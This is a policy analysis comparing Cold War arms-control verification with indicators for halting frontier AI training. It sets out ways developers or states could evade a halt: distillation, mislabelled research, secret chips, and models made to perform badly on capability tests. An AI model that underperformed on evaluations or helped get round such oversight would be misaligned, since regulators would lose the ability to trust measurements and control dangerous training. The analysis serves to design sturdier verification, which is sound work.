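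A November 1975 draft in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed the definition of a heavy missile as unresolved. SALT II settled it in 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by the American Presidency Project, defines a heavy missile as one that exceeds the heaviest light missile either side had deployed on the day of signature. That missile was the Soviet SS-19, so the Soviet Union had in effect moved the boundary to where it wanted by building a missile of that size.

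### Presuming the worst about a whole type

SALT II allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads or, in the case of bombers, long-range cruise missiles. Satellite images could not show how many warheads were on a missile inside a silo, but each side could watch the other's flight tests with radar and listen to the missile's radio signals to learn whether it released several warheads.

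The negotiators therefore based the count on testing. Under the clause that Law Insider reproduces, once a launcher had been "developed and tested" for missiles with multiple warheads, all launchers of that type counted towards the lower limit, except those used for tests and training. If a country had 100 silos of one type and put multiple warheads in only 40, all 100 would count. The country would use up more of its allowance, but nobody would have to open a silo to check, and the country would gain nothing by claiming that a particular missile had only one warhead.

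An AI agreement could use the same presumption. If a developer had once used a cluster design for frontier training, inspectors could count every cluster of that design as training capacity, whatever the owner said it was running.

SALT II had weaker rules for new missiles. Each side could introduce one new type of light ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the load it can carry) differed from an existing missile's by more than 5 per cent. The Soviet Union named the SS-24 as its new type and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the SS-13, a 1960s missile. The United States calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was too large for it to count as a modernised SS-13. The Soviet government replied that the Americans had the SS-13's figures wrong. Neither side could weigh the other's missiles, so they could not reliably verify a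 difference as small as 5 per cent.

Missiles under test radio measurements of their performance to the ground, and encrypting these signals made the evidence worse. SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. When the Americans complained, the Soviet side asked which signals they needed. The Americans would not say, because the answer would have shown how much their listening stations could pick up. A rule that allows secrecy until it obstructs an inspector has this problem, so an AI company that redacted its training records under a similar rule could ask its auditors which records they needed.

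The US Senate never ratified SALT II. Both governments promised to observe it anyway, but the United States abandoned that promise in 1986, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

### A limit on explosions, measured from abroad

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is probably the closest Cold War parallel to a trigger for halting AI training, because it limited a quantity that outsiders had to estimate from indirect signs. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in July 1974. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

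van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, describe how the negotiators arrived at that figure. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised it to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could have monitored any of the three, so van der Vink and Paine conclude that the Americans most likely picked the figure that would least disturb their own weapons programme.

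The limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976. Until then both sides could test at higher yields, and the Americans tested warheads at two to seven times the future limit. The director of Lawrence Livermore, a US weapons laboratory, later testified that this gave the United States the data it needed for its next generation of warheads. AI developers who knew when a halt would start could likewise complete their largest training runs beforehand.

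To estimate a yield, seismologists measured the strength of the first waves to arrive from an explosion and converted it into kilotons with a formula based on tests of known size. Evernden and Marsh give the formula for large explosions at the American test site in Nevada, where m is the seismic magnitude:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × m − 4.95

The Nevada formula overestimated the size of Soviet tests. The *Executive Summary* of a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains that hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy from an explosion, while the cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it strongly. American scientists had known about the problem since the 1960s. In 1965 they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

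The remedy was to subtract a correction from the Soviet magnitude before using the formula. The largest Soviet tests after 1976 had a magnitude of about 6.2, which gives:

| Correction subtracted | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | about 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the US government's choice in 1977 | about 355 kilotons |
| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's estimate for Kazakhstan | about 173 kilotons |

Evernden and Marsh supported the larger correction with data from surface waves, a second kind of wave that is much less affected by the rock deep below. Their estimate was still somewhat above the limit, but they thought small errors in the formula could explain that, and they saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150.

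The Air Force's scientific panel had agreed in 1977 that a correction was necessary, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested because it wanted to be sure not to underestimate a Soviet test. This made lawful tests near the limit look like violations, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" breaches. Some critics thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* treated it as a way for the Carter administration to avoid confronting Moscow.

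Hafemeister (2005), who was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing during the dispute, describes it in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. In 1987, US agencies split three to three over whether the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. The arms control agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Secretary's office believed it had, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. President Ronald Reagan broke the tie in favour of the accusation.

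The Office of Technology Assessment found that, depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods gave estimates above the limit for about as many American tests. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will place about half of the readings above the limit.

Random error also gives a cheat less room than it seems to. At the accuracy officials assumed, a 300-kiloton explosion had less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 kilotons or less. The tester could not know in advance which way the error would go, whereas a developer can control the direction of the error in pretraining loss.

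### The joint experiments of 1988

The treaty's protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. Seismologists could have used these yields to calibrate the formula and reduce the uncertainty. But the exchange depended on ratification, which stalled in Washington partly because senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The data arrived in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

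Reagan preferred a method called CORRTEX, which requires access to the test site. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and they calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. In August and September 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its test site.

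The first experiment embarrassed supporters of CORRTEX, which put the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Measurements from distant Soviet seismic stations gave 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The American government insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was, since CORRTEX could be wrong by 30 per cent.

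The CORRTEX measurements in Kazakhstan nevertheless changed the official American position, according to Hafemeister, who thinks the geological evidence should have been enough. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush's administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations, and the Senate consented to ratification that September.

Van der Vink and Paine blame the long delay on officials who opposed a complete test ban and exaggerated the uncertainty to prevent one. The institutions that judged whether limits were verifiable did not want further limits. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site, so he and van der Vink were not neutral either. But Hafemeister, who worked for the government, also thinks politics distorted the findings. An AI company that opposed a halt could make similar use of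 honest doubts about an indicator.

A companion treaty of 1976 extended the 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions for civil purposes, such as digging canals, but allowed groups of simultaneous explosions to total 1,500 kilotons. Neither treaty stopped weapons designers from learning more from smaller tests, which made the 150-kiloton limit matter less. A thermonuclear warhead has a first stage that sets off the second, and Evernden and Marsh infer that designers could test a first stage of 10 to 20 kilotons and extrapolate to the full weapon.

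### A radar's stated purpose

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against missiles. Large radars that warn of an attack can also help guide such defences, so the treaty allowed each country to build new warning radars only along its borders, facing outwards. It exempted radars for tracking objects in space.

In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was far from the border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft. Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, reported that a classified American analysis had found that the radar couldn't track space launches and would fill the last gap in Soviet missile warning. *Considerations on issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* sets out the Soviet counter-charge that the United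 States had put a large new radar into service in Greenland, outside its own territory.

By the end of 1986 Soviet officials accepted in private that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty, but their government still looked for a way to keep the building. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze's offer to turn the radar into an international space centre, or to dismantle it if both sides agreed on a period in which neither would leave the treaty. In October 1989 Shevardnadze admitted that the radar was "a clear violation". The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported the following May that demolition had begun.

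The treaty exempted radars used for space tracking, a purpose only the owner knew. But it also restricted a radar's location and direction, which satellites could photograph, so the Soviet explanation never became convincing. An exemption for AI "safety research" would also depend on purpose, so it would be safer if it also required something an auditor could see, such as a separate cluster with no access to the company's frontier models.

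Hafemeister considers the radar a clear-cut violation but not a militarily significant one. An agreement that relies on countable objects will tend to catch visible breaches, which are not necessarily the dangerous ones.

### Tanks that moved or changed owners

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. According to an official US history published online by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union declared 20,694 tanks in the region when the parties exchanged data the day before signing. It had held 41,580 there in July 1988.

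The army had destroyed, exported or converted some of them, but it had sent thousands more beyond the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. In all, it moved more than 50,000 pieces of equipment east in 1990. The Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals* notes that this was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. A US Senate report, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, gives several reasons for the withdrawal, including the Soviet defence establishment's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. The move also cut the number of units open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

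American officials at first suspected that the Soviet figures were short by 20,000 to 40,000 items. By January 1991 US intelligence agencies had cut the estimate to between 2,000 and 3,000. As with the test ban, an early estimate had made the other side look much worse than it was.

The Soviet army had also relabelled equipment that stayed in Europe. It transferred three divisions to the naval infantry and assigned more weapons to a new coastal defence force, then argued that the treaty did not cover naval units. Together these units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Another 1,791 armoured vehicles, described by the Soviet Union as internal security equipment, went to the force that operated nuclear missiles.

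The other parties did not accept the new labels. Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart that 22 countries had signed "and only one has changed the rules", and the United States refused to ratify. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to count the naval equipment and to cut its other holdings by equal numbers: 933 tanks, 1,725 vehicles and 1,080 guns. It could meet part of the pledge by modifying 753 vehicles into a version that the treaty did not limit. It kept the naval units off the list for routine inspection, but they remained open to challenge inspections.

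Moscow also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995. That promise was only politically binding and gave other states no right to inspect, though the equipment was supposed to be visible to satellites. Russia missed the deadline, citing the cost, and the parties accepted a new one in 2000.

A regional limit on AI chips would encourage the same manoeuvre, and chips are easier to ship than tanks. The CFE settlement worked best for equipment that stayed inside the treaty area, where the parties could count it regardless of its new label.

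### START and the bombers it undercounted

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers, to 6,000 on each side. It retained the presumption from SALT II in a stricter form. The text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor assigns a new type of missile the largest number of warheads with which its owner has ever flight-tested it. For some new types, there was also a minimum based on lifting power. If a missile could carry 3,000 kilograms and the lightest warhead tested on it weighed 250, the calculation would be:

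0.4 × 3,000 / 250 = 4.8

The missile would count as having at least four warheads even if every test had used one, so the owner could not keep the count low by testing a powerful missile with a light load and adding warheads later. START also banned most encryption of test signals and required the parties to exchange recordings of them. Inspectors could look under the covers of selected missiles to count the warheads.

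Bombers received the opposite treatment. The rules in the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* and the capacities in a Washington Post article of April 1990 show the difference:

| Bomber | Weapons it could carry | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 150) | up to 20 | 10 |
| Soviet, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles (first 180) | up to 16 | 8 |
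| Either side's, with only bombs or short-range missiles | up to 24 on a B-1 | 1 |

The first 150 American cruise-missile bombers could carry 1,500 more warheads than the treaty counted, equal to a quarter of its warhead limit. The Post called this "deliberate undercounting". The negotiators accepted it because bombers take hours to reach their targets and their commanders can recall them, which makes them less useful than missiles for a surprise attack. Both sides knew the size of the undercount, it applied to a fixed number of aircraft, and Soviet inspectors could check that no B-52 carried more than 20 weapons. Regulators who wanted to count only part of the compute spent on safety could set similar conditions.

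When a count depends on where weapons are, moving them can lower it. Under a later agreement, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted bomber weapons only if they were on aircraft or stored at bomber bases. The Federation of American Scientists (2010) reports that it then moved large numbers of them to central storage, so they no longer counted. The New START treaty of 2010 counted each bomber as one warhead, so a base with 22 B-52s counts as 22 warheads even if hundreds of weapons are stored there. American officials said they had wanted to count the actual weapons, but Russia had refused in order to avoid inspections. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defends the rule partly because each side can still track the other's bombers by satellite.

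### Inspectors and commissions

A limit of zero leaves less to argue about than a higher limit. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, and American inspectors watched the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk. But in 1990, 72 missiles of a banned type turned up in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, which were not parties to the treaty. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect. The Americans had not asked about such arrangements during the negotiations, partly because they did not want to discuss the missiles they shared with West Germany.

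Most of the other INF complaints were small. Soviet crews moved missiles on the wrong vehicles and parked some just outside a declared site, and for ten days the Soviets refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving Votkinsk. After talks, the Soviets changed how they transported missiles, the parties redrew the site boundaries, and the Americans modified their X-ray procedure. Hafemeister regards these cases mainly as sloppiness and disagreement over procedure, which a joint commission is well placed to resolve.

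Commissions did much less about deliberate breaches. The United States complained about the Krasnoyarsk radar for more than five years, including in the commission that the ABM Treaty set up for disputes. In an August 1988 statement (Federation of American Scientists, 1988), it said it could not conclude any future strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. The Soviet Union wanted such an agreement and gave way. It also gave way over the naval tanks, after the other parties held up ratification for months.

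A five-year delay was tolerable for a radar that was still unfinished. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant breach in time to deny the other side its benefit. If a commission met twice a year, as the CFE group was meant to, a 90-day training run would be over before its second session. A halt would therefore have to apply while the parties argued about whether the trigger had been reached.

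## Which indicators resist manipulation best

The parties could end such a provisional halt sooner if the indicator left little room for dispute. The indicator should also be hard to keep artificially low, and cheating should leave evidence that outsiders can find. The table compares eight candidates, assuming that the cheater is a company in a country with working courts and auditors, and that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

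| Indicator | Who holds the measurement | Cost of lowering it without losing capability | Traces of cheating | How soon a fixed limit goes stale | Does it fire before the capability exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster size and registered chips | Chip makers, a registry, inspectors | High: the company needs unregistered chips or many small sites | Sales records, equipment, staff | A 16-chip registration threshold would have to fall to one chip in 2.5 years | Yes |
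| Share of compute spent on capabilities | The company, with an auditor checking its logs | Moderate: it must disguise research or move it elsewhere | Logs, code, power readings | About 10 months, if the company's compute grows fourfold a year | Yes |
| FLOP per run | The developer, and cloud providers in part | Low: distillation and better algorithms | None if lawful, chip records if the report is false | Loses a factor of 10 in 25 months | Yes |
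| Pretraining loss | The developer | Very low | Code, data, a gap between forecast and result | Partly stale at once, since post-training continues | Yes, before reinforcement learning |
| Capability tests | The developer, unless outsiders have the model | Very low: test with little effort | Few, unless logs show unreported tests | Months for any one test | No |
| AI's share of AI research | The developer | Low: change the unit or the list of tasks | Few | Unknown, since nobody knows which share is dangerous | Partly: it describes the model that helps to build the next one |
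| Company size | Accountants and tax offices | High for a leading company | Accounts, contracts | Slowly, until small companies catch up | Yes, but it is the same for every run |
| Electricity use | Utilities | Moderate: spread the work among sites | Meters, cooling equipment | Faster than FLOP, because chips also become more efficient | Yes, roughly |

### Published comparisons

Heim and Koessler favoured compute in 2024 because developers can estimate it early and outsiders can verify it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a compute threshold spares small companies and universities, but gives an example of the irregular progress that Hooker described. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, an official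 who watched only FLOP or loss would have had no warning of the jump.

Outsiders also can't yet verify FLOP totals as well as that argument assumes. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' self-reported figures, without an independent technical check. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its built-in software.

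Opinions on loss are more divided. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who considers it a much better guide than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for a large part of the recent acceleration. Larsen and colleagues think loss is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe), since loss is at least a number, but they would use a loss limit only as part of a wider regime.

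These comparisons rest mainly on argument. Kimpson and colleagues came closest to a trial when they tested eight ways to disguise training, using simulated power records. Ansari found no study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

### Finke's criteria

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, offers a more systematic way to compare conditions in a treaty. Finke asks when states should relax a limit on training compute and judges each possible condition by four criteria:

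- Accuracy: the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies put great effort into satisfying it regardless of its purpose.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition, from evidence that they all trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state can still leave the agreement if its view of the risks changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

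Finke finds that more accurate indicators are generally harder to verify. A fixed time limit scores high on verifiability but low on accuracy, because it is a poor measure of risk. Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. The same tradeoff applies to triggers for a halt. A thorough capability test measures the danger most directly, but inspectors can count chips much more reliably.

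Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. In this ranking, Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic gains from AI.

Verifiability should probably rank higher for a conditional halt than for Finke's limit. If the parties can't agree on whether they have met a condition for relaxing Finke's limit, the limit stays and they lose some benefits. If they can't agree on whether a developer has reached a trigger for a halt, training continues unless the treaty says otherwise, so the halt may never start.

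Finke also considers manipulation in the opposite direction. If a treaty relaxed its limit only after a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. If accidents triggered a halt, a company that was behind could cause an accident to stop the leader. A competitor would find it much harder to raise the leader's chip count or lower its pretraining loss.

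Limits on capability itself would not need a proxy, and Finke believes such limits are possible in principle. However, nobody has yet defined capability levels in a way that would withstand deliberate gaming, so Finke prefers a more verifiable limit with conditions for relaxing it.

### A developer that stays under 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an agreement halts any run that would exceed 10^25 FLOP, counted by the European rule. Before the agreement, a company lawfully trained a strong model in the 90-day run that used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It now builds a successor, using 5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, 3.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning and 10^24 to have the old model write private training data:

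5 × 10^24 + 3.5 × 10^24 + 10^24 = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The company does the work in 55 days on 5,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, without hiding anything. Its algorithms are three times as efficient as those used for the old model, so the run is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP with the old algorithms. The old model's training data and the extra reinforcement learning may raise the new model's capability further.

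The total would not trigger the FLOP limit, because it is 5 per cent too low. This result depends heavily on the counting rule. Casper and colleagues would add the compute used to train the old model, which brings the total to about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The run would also trigger MIRI's separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, since the reinforcement learning alone used 35 times that amount.

A limit on pretraining loss probably wouldn't trigger a halt either. With the better algorithms, the new pretraining is equivalent to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about half the compute used for the old model. The new model's loss should therefore be slightly higher than the old one's, so a limit that allowed the old model would allow this one too. The company could still make large gains afterwards through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with o3.

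Electricity use would reveal little. The chips draw about 5 megawatts, half the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site's cooling equipment to become conspicuous. At a known data centre, electricity use would be high whatever the chips were doing.

Inspectors could use the chip registry to find the cluster, because 5,000 chips are far above any proposed registration threshold. The run could still go ahead, because even the strictest proposed ban on computing speed starts at about 10,000 H100s. Inspectors also could not use the registry to prove that the company had obeyed the FLOP limit, because the chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^25 operations in 55 days at full speed.

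An audit of all the company's compute would be more useful. Suppose the company has 50,000 H100-equivalents, so the run takes 10 per cent of them, and the experiments behind its better methods take another 25 per cent. Capabilities work would then use 35 per cent of its compute, and the company would exceed a 20 per cent cap before the model was finished. To hide this, it would have to disguise research that uses 15 per cent of its compute, which is two and a half times the error that Dean and Larsen think a strong audit would leave. But a company with ten times as many chips could do the same work and report only 3.5 per cent, so a cap on the share should be paired with a limit on the absolute amount of compute used for capabilities.

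Capability tests would trigger a halt if the evaluators had the right tools and enough time, but only once the model existed. A test run after pretraining would miss any capabilities that reinforcement learning added later.

A trigger based on AI's share of AI research might fire before the training run began, because that share depends on how much work the previous model already does. Whether it fires could also depend on how the share is measured. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research work, but AI-driven research used only about 12 per cent of its research compute, so a 20 per cent trigger would fire on the first measure but not the second.

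Company size would make no difference to this run. If the company earned more than $500 million a year, a revenue test would cover it before, during and after training.

### The ranking

Counts of registered chips resist manipulation best. A company that wants a lower count has to obtain unregistered chips, and the firms that make and sell them keep records it can't easily alter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. Chip counts are a poor measure of capability, but, as Lifland argues, the other compute indicators fail if a company has unmonitored chips.

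The audited share of compute ranks second, if the agreement also limits the absolute amount. It is the only indicator in the worked case that covers experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning before the new model is finished. Its weak point is that it relies on classifying work as capabilities work or something else. Dean and Larsen hope that a legal duty to report would make chief executives check their staff's classifications, because they would not want to sign a false statement. They also acknowledge that executives might lie or be deceived by employees.

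FLOP per run ranks third. An official can act on the estimate before training starts, and a developer that files a false report has to account for the time thousands of chips spent working. But the honest developer in the worked case trained a more capable model and stayed below the limit, so the indicator needs a broad counting rule and a limit that falls over time.

Whether capability tests or pretraining loss resist manipulation better depends on who does the measuring. If outside evaluators have the finished model, the company's tools and permission to train it further, tests are better because they cover gains from every stage of development. If the company tests its own model, loss is better because cheating on it leaves more evidence. Davidmanheim and Kaplan disagree about how easily a developer could game loss, and no experiment has settled this.

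AI's share of AI research ranks below both because the company chooses the tasks and the unit of measurement, and often grades the results. It is, however, closest to what Kaplan most wants to avoid, AI improving itself without human oversight. Anthropic also expects its published measurements to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. A slowdown would be meant to cause some of that shift, but outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from gaming.

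Electricity use ranks last as a trigger, though it can reveal chips that a company falsely reports as idle. Company size does not belong in the ranking because it cannot show when training should stop.

This ranking gives more weight to resisting manipulation than to measuring danger precisely. A reader who puts accuracy first, as Finke does, could reasonably rank capability tests run by outsiders first. Dean and Larsen's audit also holds second place only provisionally, since nobody has yet tested it against a company trying to cheat.

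### Combining indicators

FLOP per run, pretraining loss and electricity use all failed to flag the model in the worked case, because its extra capability came from better methods and an older model. An agreement that used all three would have worked no better than one that used FLOP alone. Combining indicators helps when a developer needs a different trick to get around each one.

The rule for combining them matters as much as the choice. Suppose each of three indicators catches 70 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

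- If any one can trigger a halt, the agreement catches 1 − 0.3^3, or 97 per cent, of dangerous runs and stops 1 − 0.95^3, or 14 per cent, of harmless ones.
- If all three must agree, it catches 0.7^3, or 34 per cent, of dangerous runs and stops about 0.01 per cent of harmless ones.
- If two of the three must agree, it catches 78 per cent of dangerous runs and stops 0.7 per cent of harmless ones.

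On average, in a year with 10 dangerous runs and 100 harmless ones, the "any one" rule would miss 0.3 dangerous runs and stop 14 harmless ones. The "all three" rule would miss between six and seven dangerous runs and almost never stop a harmless one.

If the indicators share a weakness, the "any one" rule helps less. In the extreme case, all three miss the same 30 per cent of dangerous runs, so the rule catches only 70 per cent. It could still stop 14 per cent of harmless runs, because the false alarms may have unrelated causes.

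These figures also assume that developers don't respond to the rule. Requiring several indicators to agree makes gaming easier. Under an "all three" rule, a developer that wants to avoid a halt only has to keep the easiest indicator from triggering. If pretraining loss is one of the three, the developer can raise it with almost no effort and ignore the other two. Under an "any one" rule, it has to keep all three from triggering at once, so the effort adds up.

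False alarms do harm beyond lost training time. American accusations based on doubtful yield estimates helped to delay the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and companies that had lost harmless runs would press governments to leave a halt agreement. As a compromise, any single indicator could trigger an inspection and a short pause, with a second indicator of a different type required for a longer halt. With the numbers above, inspectors would examine about 14 harmless runs a year, and fewer than one a year would face the longer halt.

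Chip registration, the audited compute share and tests by outsiders suit this arrangement because they have different weaknesses. To game all three, a developer would have to obtain unregistered chips, mislabel research and make a model perform badly even for evaluators who could train it further. Kaplan's proposed combination of four measures covers more kinds of danger, but the developer would produce all four, so they would share a weakness unless embedded evaluators took the measurements independently.

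### Companies and states

A company's best ways to game the indicators are lawful or hard to prove, such as distilling an older model, hiring a contractor or giving research a harmless label. A large secret cluster is riskier because the company's accounts, cloud bills or employees could reveal it. Broad counting rules and audits of the whole company therefore matter most. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests placing inspectors in data centres and laboratories, where they could question staff about their work. It compares carrying out an unapproved run with inspectors present to getting a plane off a runway without an air-traffic controller noticing.

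A government that wants to cheat has less need for labels. It can control the electricity company, the courts and the business register, so rivals would have little reason to trust evidence from any of them. Loss limits and capability tests apply only to models that the government admits to having. The compute audit covers only sites that foreign inspectors may enter, which may not include the military data centres that worry Barnett.

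Chip registration is still the indicator that best resists manipulation by states because chips can be registered at the factory, although it may miss chips sold earlier. For declared sites, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would leave enough speed to serve text to users but too little to exchange training updates efficiently. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but not to the code. Training methods that compress updates as heavily as Covenant-72B's would require a much tighter limit.

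A secret site needs fewer chips to break a low compute limit than a high one. A low limit therefore works well within a country that can inspect its own companies, but poorly between rival countries that lack a nearly complete chip registry.

States outside the agreement could also build frontier data centres openly. Finke recommends letting a party withdraw on four months' notice, roughly as long as the fastest such data centre so far took to build. An agreement would be easier to sustain if its members had enough warning to respond before an outsider caught up.

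How much inspection governments will accept depends partly on how seriously they take the danger. Finke points out that states which feared nuclear war agreed to international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as too intrusive. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, expect verification to make more cooperation possible between the two countries, since each would have better reason to believe the other was keeping its commitments.

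Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips would reduce the need for such access. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Governments that wanted a verifiable halt sooner would have to rely on chip registries, inspectors and, where they still disagreed, switching the chips off.
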